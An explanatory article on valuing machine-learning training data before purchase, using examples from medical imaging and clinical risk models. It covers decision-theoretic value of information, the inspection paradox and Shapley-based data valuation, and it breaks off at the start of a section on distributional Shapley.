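# Estimating the worth of training data before acquiring it

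## What it means to value data one does not yet have

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning model learns its task. A model that reads medical images learns from scans, each labelled by a radiologist, and a language model learns mostly from text. A developer can collect such examples, license them, obtain them through a partnership or pay a supplier to produce them. In every case the developer must commit money before knowing how much the data will improve the model. Estimating the worth of training data in advance means trying to reduce that uncertainty, using tools from statistics, machine learning and the economics of information. The sums involved can be large. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) collects public reports of data deals from 2020 to 2025, some of them worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

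A hospital team might have 10,000 labelled scans and a model that misclassifies 13.2% of new ones. The team wants to reduce the error to 10%. It could label more of the hospital's own scans, buy another hospital's archive, or commission new scans, for instance of patients with a rare condition or from a new type of scanner. The team does not know whether each option would lower the error to 10%, leave it unchanged or raise it.

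### Score, marginal gain and source

To measure error at all, the team needs a validation set: held-out examples that represent the task it cares about and on which the model never trains. The score function, written V(D), is the performance on that fixed test of a model trained on dataset D. If the score is the percentage of validation scans that the model classifies correctly, the team's present data give V(D) = 86.8. For a candidate dataset S, the marginal gain is the rise in the score when the team adds S to what it already holds:

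marginal gain of S = V(D ∪ S) − V(D)

where D ∪ S means the two datasets pooled. The team is looking for a marginal gain of 3.2 percentage points.

In *SecDVA*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) define the value of a dataset S in the same way, as the model's score on the buyer's own test set after using the data minus its score before. They add that this value depends on the training procedure, the kind of model and its starting state, and the criterion of success, as well as on the examples in S. Ideally a buyer would measure the gain from the best possible use of S, but finding that use is usually intractable, so in practice the buyer fixes one procedure and measures the gain under it.

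The size of the validation set limits how precisely a buyer can measure an improvement. With 500 validation scans, an error of 13.2% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, nearly half the improvement the team is after. (Two models tested on the same scans share some of this chance variation, so a comparison between them is usually less noisy.) Using the validation set to choose data adds another problem, because the chosen data may suit those scans but not others. *DAVED* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case of a buyer with a single validation example, who will pick training data that resemble that example and do badly on everything else. The paper also proves that, for linear models, the extra error from choosing data in this way can in the worst case be as large as a multiple of σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, d the number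 of input features and n the number of validation examples. A buyer who threw away all the training data and trained on the validation examples alone would face error of the same order. Although the bound covers only the worst case for linear models, a buyer who ranks hundreds of candidate datasets on a few hundred scans should take it seriously.

A dataset is a fixed collection of examples. A data source is the supplier, archive, population or collection method from which a buyer can get data of one kind. The distinction matters because buyers often judge one and pay for the other. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Distribution Valuation*, describe a buyer who sees a small preview from each of several vendors and must decide whose full dataset or continuing stream to buy. The preview is of little use for training, but it gives the buyer evidence about the source.

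### Why two buyers value the same data differently

D, the data the buyer already has, appears in both terms of the marginal gain, so the gain depends on it. Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Neither Consent nor Property*, saw this in fieldwork on China's data market between 2022 and 2025, which included more than 30 interviews and advisory work for a start-up that wanted hospital images. Young firms with little data gained materially from each new batch of images, while firms with large repositories would pay much less for more of the same. Zhang and Zhu represent the effect with a weight that shrinks as the buyer's stock grows, such as e^(−ρx), where x is the number of examples the buyer holds and ρ is a positive constant. The formula is a modelling choice, not a measurement. Their interviews also suggest that volume is often a poor measure of the value of medical data, since another 10,000 routine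 cases from a minor hospital may add little if they contain no rare conditions.

Buyers with equally accurate models can also value the same dataset differently if their models make different errors. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) gives the example of two AI providers, each with a classifier that screens responses for harmful content. Provider A's classifier wrongly flags 20 of 100 safe responses and misses 40 of 100 harmful ones. Provider B's wrongly flags 16 and misses 44. Both are 70% accurate on equal numbers of safe and harmful responses. A dataset that would correct every missed harmful response and 55% of the false alarms would raise A's accuracy to 95.5% and B's to 96.4%. The difference is small because the classifiers make similar errors. It would be larger between a hospital whose model misses tumours and one whose model raises false alarms.

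Huang and colleagues then point out that provider A could first reset its own classifier to let every response through. On its own, the classifier's accuracy would drop to 50%, but all its errors would now be of the kind that the new data correct completely, so the combined system would reach 100%. The rise from 95.5% to 100% comes only from changing how A combines the same dataset with what it already has. B can do the same, which removes the difference between the two providers. The example is stylised, but it illustrates Wang and colleagues' warning that a dataset has no value apart from a way of using it.

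The marginal gain can also be negative. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on mammograms from a Canadian breast-screening programme, where cancers are few and subtle. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen suspicious image above a randomly chosen normal one, was 0.737 (0.5 is guessing). The researchers then added confirmed abnormal cases from two public collections, keeping the test set fixed, and the AUC fell to 0.644 with one collection, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. When they retrained the model's final layer to identify which collection an image came from, it did so almost perfectly, even though all the images had been preprocessed identically. This suggests that the AUC fell because the model could lower its training error by recognising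 the added collections, whose images were all abnormal, instead of the disease.

This is close to the worst way of adding data, since every outside image carried the same label, and the researchers tested only one image encoder, which they kept frozen. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test on chest X-rays, with both healthy and diseased patients from every source. Using four large datasets and nine diagnostic labels, they trained on one hospital's data, then added a second hospital's and tested on both. They measured accuracy on the worst-served of four groups (patients with and without the disease at each hospital). This accuracy fell in 47 of 108 settings, or 43%, even though the added data came from one of the hospitals in the test. The mechanism seems similar. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one dataset and 1.3% in another, so the hospital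 of origin becomes a clue to the diagnosis, and a misleading one for patients who do not fit the pattern. Extra data almost always helped with enlarged hearts but seldom with pneumonia. Worst-group accuracy is a severe criterion, and a buyer who cares about the average might have judged some of these 47 purchases a success. Still, the team with 10,000 scans clearly needs more reason to buy the other hospital's archive than that it contains more images of the same kind.

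Candidate datasets also affect one another's value. Two archives may each look useful but largely duplicate each other, or one may help only when combined with the other. For this reason, *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026), which concerns data for refining language models, holds that the value of a dataset "cannot be assessed in isolation". Each additional archive doubles the number of possible purchases, so ten archives allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, including buying none.

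### Before and after, points and money

Much of the research on data valuation is retrospective: it measures how much data already in hand contributed to a trained model. Data Shapley, for example, divides the credit for a model's score among its training examples. A researcher who does this can retrain the model with and without any part of the data. Prospective valuation is an estimate made before the buyer has the data, and it has to manage without that comparison. What the buyer can hope for is an expectation,

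E[ V(D ∪ S) − V(D) | I ],

the average marginal gain over everything S might turn out to be, given the information I that the buyer has been able to gather. Lu and colleagues insist on the separation. In their view the retrospective methods are well suited to assigning credit after the fact and poorly suited to deciding what to buy, partly because a market requires the decision before the buyer has full access, and partly because of the overfitting to validation data described above.

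The marginal gain is a predictive value, in points of performance. To compare it with a price, the buyer needs a monetary value, in a currency. Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris (2020), in *Try Before You Buy*, divide the buyer's problem in the same way. Let v(a) be the money that a model of accuracy a brings in. A buyer should then pay a price p for a dataset that moves accuracy from a₀ to a₁ if

v(a₁) − v(a₀) ≥ p.

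They think the conversion into money is probably the easier half, since most companies can look up how better recommendations affected past sales. That is plausible for an online shop, but a hospital team may have no such record, and its v may jump at a threshold. If the clinicians will use the model only at an error of 10% or less, a fall from 13.2% to 11% is worth nothing. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas are less optimistic and describe a "translation gap" between the technical measures that AI researchers report and the prices that economists need. For Zhang and Zhu, what a firm can earn from a dataset also depends on its engineering capacity and its means of bringing a product to market, so two firms with the same marginal gain may rationally make different offers.

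### What the buyer can see

The information I in the formula above ranges from almost nothing to everything. At the low end, the buyer has only a description of how many scans there are, which machines and years they come from, and what labels they have. *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (2025) treats this as normal, with buyers generally unable to inspect the raw data and relying on metadata. When Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris surveyed more than 75 marketplaces, almost all sellers offered a description and a price, sometimes with an outdated sample. The picture is somewhat better in *A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models* (2022), where 67% of companies had information on their websites about how a buyer could see, test or customise data before paying. Free samples were by far the most common method, and some companies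 offered trial periods, demonstrations or ratings of sellers.

A pilot sample, a small part of a source that the buyer can examine before deciding, shows image quality, label format and the more common kinds of case, but it often misses rare ones. If a condition appears in one scan in 1,000, a random pilot sample of 200 scans has an 82% chance of containing no example of it, although every 10,000 scans in the archive would hold about ten. Zhang and Zhu report that buyers of hospital data face the same difficulty in practice. These buyers ask for extracts and start with small purchases, but they cannot tell from the extracts how well the source covers rare cases or how reliable its records are at scale. So they "price the dataset by pricing the seller", as Zhang and Zhu put it, and look at the hospital's rank instead.

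In a protected test, the buyer learns how its model would score with the data but never holds the data, because the computation runs in a closed environment or under encryption. Both sides have reasons to want such a test. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) considers a broker and a buyer who each hold private data and may each refuse to send it before they agree on a sale. Wang and colleagues note that without protection, a buyer might reconstruct the seller's examples from intermediate results, and a seller who computes the score alone might inflate it.

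Full access is what the team has to its own 10,000 scans, and what it would have to the archive after paying for it.

### Arrow's inspection problem

Sellers hold data back because a buyer who already has it no longer needs to pay for it, yet a buyer cannot know what it is worth until they have it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), calling it "a fundamental paradox in the determination of demand for information". *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) calls it the "buyers' inspection paradox" and connects it with another problem, that sellers tend to know more about quality than buyers do. Zhang and Zhu doubt that this second problem applies to hospital data, where the seller often doesn't know what the archive would do for a particular buyer's model either.

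Arrow allowed that a buyer could look first and pay later if the seller kept property rights in the use of the information. Contracts and licences partly secure such rights, but Arrow expected the rights to be incomplete, and a dataset is easy to copy in full. Training data have an advantage over the inventions Arrow had in mind because they are divisible. Seeing 200 scans does not give a buyer the use of 50,000. A seller can therefore offer a pilot sample, although it can miss rare cases. A protected test goes further by letting the buyer learn the score without obtaining the data.

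Where neither is available, Arrow predicted that buyers would fall back on the average value of that class of information in the past. The hospital-rank rule in China looks like an example. Arrow also explained that because information has "differing values for different economic agents", buyers who go by the average will buy the wrong amount, and some of the data will go to the wrong buyers. A top-ranked hospital's archive may be a poor purchase for a team whose patients and scanners are unlike that hospital's.

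### Three questions

The team's options lead to three different questions, and the methods for answering them differ because the available evidence does.

*What is more of the same data worth?* The hospital team faces this question when it considers labelling more of its own scans. Arrow's problem does not arise because the team owns the source. It can train on 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 of its scans, measure how the score rises, and extrapolate past 10,000, at the risk that the trend does not continue that far.

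The team has no such history with a new source like the other hospital's archive, so it has to estimate the archive's worth from a description, a pilot sample or a protected test. It also has to allow for overlap with its own scans and for the possibility that adding the archive would do harm.

A team that commissions patient scans cannot inspect them beforehand because they do not exist yet. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that in such deals the buyer pays for a production process rather than an existing asset. The team can specify the scans it wants, and it may be able to approximate them with synthetic ones, made by a simulator or a generative model. It could then measure the marginal gain from the synthetic scans and use that to forecast the gain from the real ones, but it would have few or no real scans of that kind to check how closely the synthetic ones resemble them.

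## The expected value of a dataset to a decision maker

A buyer who is unsure how much a dataset will help can still work out the value of learning more before deciding. The method comes from statistical decision theory, where information has value if it can change what someone does. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) set out the definitions, and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) applied the same reasoning to a company bidding for a contract.

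The decision maker chooses an action a, such as buying an archive or declining it. The payoff u(a, θ) depends on the action and on θ, a fact the decision maker does not know, such as the marginal gain from the archive. The prior is the probability distribution the decision maker assigns to θ before seeing further evidence. Someone who must act on the prior alone does best by choosing the action with the highest expected payoff, which is max_a E[u(a, θ)].

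If the decision maker could learn θ first, they could choose the best action for each possible θ. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average improvement this would bring:

EVPI = E[ max_a u(a, θ) ] − max_a E[ u(a, θ) ].

Real evidence seldom settles the matter. If the decision maker will see a dataset D that only shifts the probabilities of θ, the average improvement is the expected value of sample information (EVSI):

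EVSI = E_D[ max_a E[ u(a, θ) | D ] ] − max_a E[ u(a, θ) ].

The outer average is over every possible dataset D because the decision maker does not have D yet. For each possible D, they find the action that would be best after seeing it and weight the resulting payoff by the probability of that D.

The EVSI can never exceed the EVPI, so the EVPI is a quick upper limit on what any study is worth, however large. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the cost of obtaining D from the EVSI to get the expected net gain of sampling. This subtraction makes sense only if payoffs and costs are measured in the same unit and the decision maker cares equally about each additional unit. The unit can be something other than money. Raiffa and Schlaifer imagine a clinic director who uses the number of patients cured to measure both the benefit of a new drug and the cost of testing it. A start-up that would go bankrupt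 after one failed purchase does not care equally about each additional dollar, because losing $250,000 would matter to it far more than gaining the same amount.

### Valuing a test before a purchase

Suppose a dataset costs $250,000. The buyer thinks it has a 0.4 probability of improving the model enough to earn $500,000, and that otherwise it will earn nothing. Buying has an expected payoff of 0.4 × $500,000 − $250,000 = −$50,000 and declining has a payoff of zero, so without more evidence the buyer declines.

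With perfect information, the buyer would buy the dataset only if it were useful, so would gain $250,000 with probability 0.4. The EVPI is therefore $100,000.

Now suppose the seller allows a pilot test that comes out positive for 80% of useful datasets and for 10% of useless ones. Bayes' rule gives the buyer's position after each result:

| Test result | Probability of this result | Chance that the dataset is useful | Expected payoff of buying |
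|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.38 | 84.2% | $171,053 |
| Negative | 0.62 | 12.9% | −$185,484 |

The buyer would buy after a positive result and decline after a negative one, for an expected payoff of 0.38 × $171,053 = $65,000. Without the test the buyer would get zero, so the EVSI is $65,000, which is the most the buyer should pay for the test.

This is the value of testing the dataset, not the value of the dataset itself. The dataset's expected worth is $200,000, which is less than its price, and the test is valuable because it might show that the dataset is worth buying. If the price fell to $150,000, the buyer would buy the dataset without a test, for an expected gain of $50,000. The test would still be worth $53,000, but because it might prevent a bad purchase. At a price of $50,000, the buyer would buy the dataset even after a negative result, so the test would be worth nothing.

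A test can also be informative and still have no value. If it came out positive for 50% of useful datasets and 40% of useless ones, a positive result would raise the chance that the dataset is useful from 40% to 45%. At $250,000 the buyer needs that chance to be above 50%, so they would decline whatever the result.

### Simulating datasets that nobody has collected

In that example the buyer was deciding whether to acquire a dataset, and the pilot test supplied the evidence. The same formula can value the training data directly, with the data themselves as the evidence. In that case θ is the true relation between the inputs and the outcome, and the action is the choice of which model to use. The EVSI of n training examples is then the average improvement in payoff from having them. Few realistic models allow an exact calculation, but a developer can estimate the average by simulation:

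1. Draw a possible truth θ from the prior.
2. Draw a future dataset of n examples from a world in which θ is true.
3. Add these examples to the existing data and train the model.
4. Score the trained model against θ.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 thousands of times and average the scores. Then subtract the average score of the best present option against the same truths.
6. Repeat the whole procedure for each sample size under consideration.

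The hard part is step 1. A developer with a pilot sample can use the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives each example in the sample a random weight and treats the weighted sample as one possible version of the whole population. New weights give a new possible truth, and with a small sample these truths vary widely. But the method can only reweight examples that the developer already has. If the pilot sample happens to contain no patient with a rare condition, no simulated population will contain one either, and the simulation will find no value in collecting such patients. (A generator fitted to the pilot sample has a similar weakness.)

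### Clinical risk models

Mohsen Sadatsafavi, a health researcher at the University of British Columbia, and several co-authors have applied these methods to models that predict a patient's risk of some event. They measure payoff by net benefit. A doctor treats every patient whose predicted risk is at least a threshold z. A true positive is a treated patient who would have had the event, and a false positive is a treated patient who would not. Then

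net benefit = P(true positive) − P(false positive) × z/(1 − z).

The weight z/(1 − z) follows from the choice of threshold. A doctor who treats patients above a risk of 2% should be indifferent between treating and not treating at 2%, where 2 patients in 100 benefit from treatment and 98 receive it needlessly. One true positive is therefore worth as much as avoiding 49 false positives. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero, and treating everyone has a net benefit that depends only on the threshold and on how common the event is. A model is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than both.

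In *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021) tested their methods on GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs in 40,830 heart-attack patients, with death within 30 days as the event. They drew 1,000 of these patients at random and built a model as if no others were available. At a threshold of 2%, the expected net benefit was 0.0478 for treating everyone, 0.0484 for the model and 0.0489 for the correct model, which gives the true average risk for patients with the same characteristics. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) was therefore 0.0005, enough to nearly double the model's advantage over treating everyone, from 0.0006 to 0.0011. When they used all 40,830 patients, the EVPI fell below 0.00001, so more data of the same kind would have added almost nothing.

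The EVPI cannot tell a developer how many more patients to recruit. Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2024), in *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development*, estimated this with a simulation like the one above, repeated 100,000 times for each sample size. They too started from 1,000 patients, but with somewhat different predictors and a threshold of 1%. The EVSI per treatment decision was 0.000049 for 1,000 additional patients and 0.00010 for 16,000. To put these figures in context, they multiplied them by the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year:

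| Additional patients | Extra true positives a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39 |
| 16,000 | 82 |
| Perfect information | 89 |

Sixteen times as much data would roughly double the benefit. A conventional formula gave a sample size of 2,013 patients for this model. Safari and colleagues found that the expected gain was still rising steeply at that size, which suggests that a developer who followed the formula might stop collecting data too early. The yearly figures assume that doctors would apply the model to every heart attack in the country, so the same data would be worth much less to a single hospital.

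In a validation study, researchers check whether doctors in a new population should use a finished model. More data will not improve the model, but they may change the decision to adopt it, much as the pilot test could change the decision to buy. Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, fitted a model to the 17,796 GUSTO-I patients from outside the United States and checked it on 500 American ones. At a threshold of 2%, the model's net benefit was 0.0020 higher than that of treating everyone. They then resampled the 500 patients 10,000 times. The model had the higher net benefit in 75.9% of the samples, and treating everyone did in the rest. The EVPI is the loss from using the model when treating everyone would have been better, averaged over all the samples. It was 0.0005, which corresponds to 400 true positives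 a year.

Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, used a similar set-up to estimate the benefit of a further study. They estimated the EVPI at 0.00125 and the EVSI of 1,000 more patients at 0.00101, equivalent to 806 true positives a year. Beyond 4,000 patients, a larger sample added little. At thresholds of 5% and 10% the EVPI was zero, because data from the first 500 patients were already enough to settle the decision.

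### How much depends on the prior

The 2024 estimate of the EVPI is two and a half times the 2022 estimate, even though both studies seem to have used the same 500 patients. Both samples contained 43 deaths, and the counts in the 2024 paper reproduce the model's advantage of 0.0020 in the earlier one. The prior appears to explain the difference. At the 2% threshold, the model missed 2 of the 43 patients who died, or 4.7%. The 2022 study used a bootstrap, which applies no adjustment to this rate. The 2024 study used a flat prior, which treats every possible rate as equally likely in advance. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary deaths, one that the model caught and one that it missed, which raises the rate to 3 in 45, or 6.7%. On these counts, the model's expected advantage over treating everyone shrinks from 0.0020 to about 0.0002. The two options are then nearly equal in expected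 value, so evidence that could settle the decision is worth more.

Neither prior is unreasonable, so there is some force to the objection that an EVSI is only as good as its prior. Raiffa and Schlaifer answered a general form of this objection by arguing that people who avoid stating their judgements still rely on them, only less openly. They said that statisticians regard the conventional cut-offs of 5% and 95% with a "superstitious awe" like that many people feel about the number 13. They also thought that a responsible decision maker's judgements usually rest on substantial evidence. This is a good argument for stating a prior, but it does not help a buyer who has little evidence to base one on.

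A buyer can check whether the decision changes across the range of plausible priors. In the purchase example, the pilot test is worth at least $20,000 for any prior probability between 20% and about 75%, so a buyer who can buy the test for $20,000 does not need to settle whether the probability is 30% or 60%. Below 11% or above 82%, the test is worth nothing because no result would change the decision.

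The buyer can also draw on outside evidence. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest using results from earlier studies, discounted for differences between populations, or asking experts for an estimate and how many observations they think it is worth. If an expert estimates a death rate of 30% and considers that estimate worth ten patients, it is equivalent to observing three deaths and seven survivals.

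As data accumulate, the prior matters less. With the full American sample of 23,034 patients, Sadatsafavi and colleagues found an EVPI of zero at the 2% threshold. Results from small samples were less stable. At the 1% threshold, the estimated EVPI rose when they increased the sample from 250 to 500 patients, although more data should on average leave less to learn. Only 13% of patients had a predicted risk below 1%, and none of them died, so the samples contained very little evidence about the patients on whom the decision depended. A buyer considering a new data source will often have similarly little relevant evidence.

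### Can free data make things worse?

EVSI is never negative. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that a rational agent always expects to do at least as well by making a free observation before acting. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof and traces a similar argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Hosiasson. Ramsey also proves the result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published sixty years after his death.

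The proof needs only a few lines. Let the possible states of the world be H_i, the possible results of the observation E_k, and the payoff of action j in state i u_ij. Define

w_jk = Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij,

which is the part of action j's expected payoff that comes from the cases where the result is E_k. Someone who observes first can choose the best action for each result. Someone who does not observe must choose one action for all of them. Therefore

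Σ_k max_j w_jk ≥ max_j Σ_k w_jk,

because the person who observes could always choose the same action every time. The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever the result. In the purchase example, buying contributes $65,000 in the cases with a positive result and −$115,000 in those with a negative one, while declining contributes zero in both. A buyer who tests first expects $65,000 + 0. Without a test, the choice is between −$50,000 and zero.

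The theorem assumes that the observation costs nothing and that making it does not change the payoffs or remove any of the options. It also assumes that the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The expectation is the agent's own, calculated from its prior and its assumptions about how the data arise. If those are wrong, an observation that looks helpful in advance may do harm on average.

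Ordinary model training does not satisfy the premises about updating and choosing. Most training procedures minimise average error on the training examples, a method called empirical risk minimisation. They do not start from a prior or choose the model with the highest expected payoff given the data, so Good's proof does not apply to them.

For example, suppose a model predicts y as w × x, with w chosen by least squares. Every example has y = 1. Almost all have x = 0.1, but one in 10,000 has x = 1. A developer with a single training example will nearly always get a common one, and the fit is then w = 10, which is exactly right for the common cases. With 100 examples, there is about a 1% chance that one of them is rare. If so, w drops to about 5.5, and the model predicts 0.55 for the common cases instead of 1. On average, the squared error on new examples rises from 0.0082 with one training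 example to 0.0101 with 100.

*Risk monotonicity* is the property that one more training example never raises a learner's expected error. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) defines the property formally and checks whether standard learners have it. *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020) discusses cases in which the expected error oscillates forever as the data grow, so no sample is large enough to guarantee that more data won't raise the error. Theoretical guarantees can hide this because they usually only bound the error from above, and the bound can fall steadily while the error goes up and down. The paper also shows that algorithms can avoid the problem without learning more slowly in the long run.

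Pooling data from different sources can violate the assumption that the data come from one population. When researchers added outside cancer images to Canadian mammograms and trained on them as if they came from the same population, the model's performance fell. Safari and colleagues' method likewise assumes that future patients will come from the same population as present ones. Its estimates therefore apply to more of a hospital's own scans, but not to another hospital's archive unless the developer also models how the two differ. Sadatsafavi and colleagues warn that wrong assumptions can be especially harmful in machine-learning models because they have so many adjustable parameters.

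The simulation's estimated gain can be negative because step 3 uses the developer's real training procedure instead of an ideal Bayesian choice. Safari and colleagues state that the EVSI never falls as the sample grows, which is true for an ideal decision maker but not necessarily for a logistic regression refitted to the pooled data. A developer should not round a negative estimate up to zero, since it may be a correct forecast of what that training procedure will do with the data.

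The developer can recover some of Good's guarantee by keeping the old model and switching to the new one only if it scores better. With a perfect comparison, free data could never lower the score. In practice the comparison depends on a validation set, and with 500 scans the developer will sometimes pick the worse model by chance.

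## The contribution of data already held

A developer who has already trained a model can also use evidence of how much each part of the training data contributed to the model's score. Using this evidence to decide what to buy depends on assumptions that often fail. If one clinic's scans contributed a great deal, for example, it seems sensible to buy more scans like them. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) suggested this when it introduced Data Shapley, now the best-known method of retrospective valuation.

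### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

The simplest measure of a source's contribution, whether the source is a whole archive or a single example, is the leave-one-out value. If N is the full set of sources, this value for source i is V(N) − V(N∖{i}), the drop in the score when the developer removes i and retrains. When two sources duplicate each other, removing either one changes little, so both get a value near zero even if the model would do badly without the pair.

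Lloyd Shapley proposed a different measure in 1953, for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. The Shapley value of source i is its marginal gain averaged over every order in which the sources could have arrived:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ],

where n is the number of sources and S runs over every subset of the others, including the empty one. The weight in the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

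Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, list the four fairness axioms behind the formula:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole rise in the score, V(N) − V(∅).
- Symmetry: two sources that add the same amount to every subset have the same value.
- Null player: a source that adds nothing to any subset has a value of zero.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two other scores, a source's value is the sum of its values for each.

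Only the Shapley value satisfies all four properties. Leave-one-out satisfies all but efficiency. Ghorbani and Zou omit efficiency and mistakenly argue that leave-one-out fails the other three.

An exact calculation requires a trained model for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, so developers use Monte Carlo estimation. They add the sources one at a time in a random order, retrain and record the gain after each addition, then average each source's gains over many such orders. Ghorbani and Zou save time by stopping each run once the score is within measurement noise of V(N) and counting the remaining gains as zero.

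### Three sources, two of them nearly the same

Suppose a developer has sources A, B and C, and A and B nearly duplicate each other.

| Sources already held | Score | Gain from adding A | Gain from adding B | Gain from adding C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| A | 80 | – | 1 | 6 |
| B | 80 | 1 | – | 6 |
| C | 70 | 16 | 16 | – |
| A and B | 81 | – | – | 6 |
| A and C | 86 | – | 1 | – |
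| B and C | 86 | 1 | – | – |
| All three | 87 | – | – | – |

A adds 30 in the two of the six possible orders where it comes first, 1 where it comes second after B, 16 where it comes second after C, and 1 in each of the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is the average of these gains, (30 + 30 + 1 + 16 + 1 + 1)/6 = 13.2. B also has a value of 13.2, and C has 10.7. Apart from rounding, the three values add up to 37, the whole rise from 50 to 87. The leave-one-out values are 1, 1 and 6, which add up to only 8.

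B has a higher Shapley value than C, but a buyer who already holds A gains 1 point from B and 6 from C. Leave-one-out happens to rank the two correctly for this buyer, but it would mislead a developer deciding what to discard. A and B each have a leave-one-out value of 1, yet dropping both would cut the score from 87 to 70.

### What Ghorbani and Zou tested

Ghorbani and Zou first checked whether low values point to bad data. They used three datasets with known labelling errors: 600 among 3,000 spam-filter messages, 100 among 1,000 flower images and 100 among 1,000 pictures of clothing. Inspecting examples in order of Shapley value, lowest first, found the errors fastest in all three. Leave-one-out values worked reasonably well on the flowers but were about as poor a guide as random inspection on the other two.

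They then trained models to predict breast and skin cancer, each on data from 1,000 patients in UK Biobank, a large health database. Removing the patients with the highest values made the predictions worse, and removing those with the lowest values made them better.

Ghorbani and Zou also tested whether Shapley values could guide which new data to acquire, using a pool of 2,000 candidate patients. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict a patient's Shapley value from the patient's features and diagnosis. Adding candidates in order of predicted value improved the cancer models more than adding them at random or by leave-one-out. Adding those with low predicted values could make the models worse. Ghorbani and Zou concluded that "high Shapley value data inform what type of new data to acquire".

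This result is real, but a buyer rarely has the data the method requires. The random forest needed every candidate's features and diagnosis, so the developer already had everything there was to buy. The original models were also weak, with accuracies of 68.7% for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

### From "this helped" to "buy more like it"

Written out in full, the argument for buying more of what helped is:

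1. Example z has a high Shapley value: it raised the score a lot, averaged over the subsets it could have joined.
2. So z also raises the score a lot when it joins all the other data the buyer holds.
3. A new example that resembles z would raise the score about as much, even though the buyer already has z.
4. The buyer can recognise such an example before paying for it.
5. So the buyer should look for examples like z and buy them.

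Using a source's Shapley value to estimate what it would add to data already held ignores diminishing returns. The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight, so a source gets as much credit for what it would add to almost no data as for what it adds to nearly all of it. *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing* (Ai, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A buyer wants to estimate an unknown quantity with a prior variance of 1, using measurements whose noise also has a variance of 1. The first measurement reduces the variance to 1/2 and the second reduces it to 1/3. If value is the fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, the second measurement is worth ½ log(3/2), or about 0.20, to a buyer who already has the first. Its Shapley value is ¼ log 3, or about 0.27, because the two measurements share the total equally.

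With many sources, the gap can be much wider. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one of I sources drawn from the same population, assuming that the score varies smoothly with the mix of data and does not depend on the amount. As I grows, the source's Shapley value typically shrinks in proportion to (log I)/I, while the paper's formulas imply that the gain from adding it to all the others shrinks in proportion to 1/I. With 100 sources, the leading terms differ by a factor of about five.

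Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* that some examples lose value faster than others as a dataset grows. The average gain from adding an example to k others was close to c/k^α, where c and α vary by example. The exponent α is most often between 1 and 1.5. When the dataset grows tenfold, an example with α = 1 loses 90% of its contribution and one with α = 1.5 loses 97%. An example's rank can therefore change, from among the most useful in a small dataset to among the least useful in a large one.

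Redundancy undermines the third line. A new example that resembles z is likely to be worth what z was worth, but for the same reason it is likely to repeat what the model has already learned from z. B adds only 1 point for a buyer who holds A because it closely resembles A. Ai and colleagues point out that a seller could resell a buyer a dataset the buyer already has, and it would still have a positive Shapley value. Similar data can still be useful, since a team with five scans of a rare condition may gain a lot from five more. But the Shapley value does not distinguish that case from A and B.

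The fourth line runs into Arrow's inspection problem, especially when the label is the expensive part. Ai and colleagues describe a setting where the buyer doesn't need to inspect the data. In a linear model with known noise, which is simpler than most models buyers care about, the expected gain depends on which inputs will be measured and not on the results. In their example, a buyer wants to predict the sum of two unknown quantities, and the sum has a prior variance of 2. Data about the sum would reduce this variance to 2/17, while data about the difference would leave it at 2. The buyer can calculate both figures before anyone collects the data.

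### Distributional Shapley

The closest bridge from held data to unseen data is distributional Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou developed with Michael Kim in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*. Data Shapley values an example within one fixed dataset, so the same scan can have different values in two hospitals' collections. Distributional Shapley averages over datasets drawn from a population instead:

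ν(z) = E[ V(S ∪ {z}) − V(S) ],

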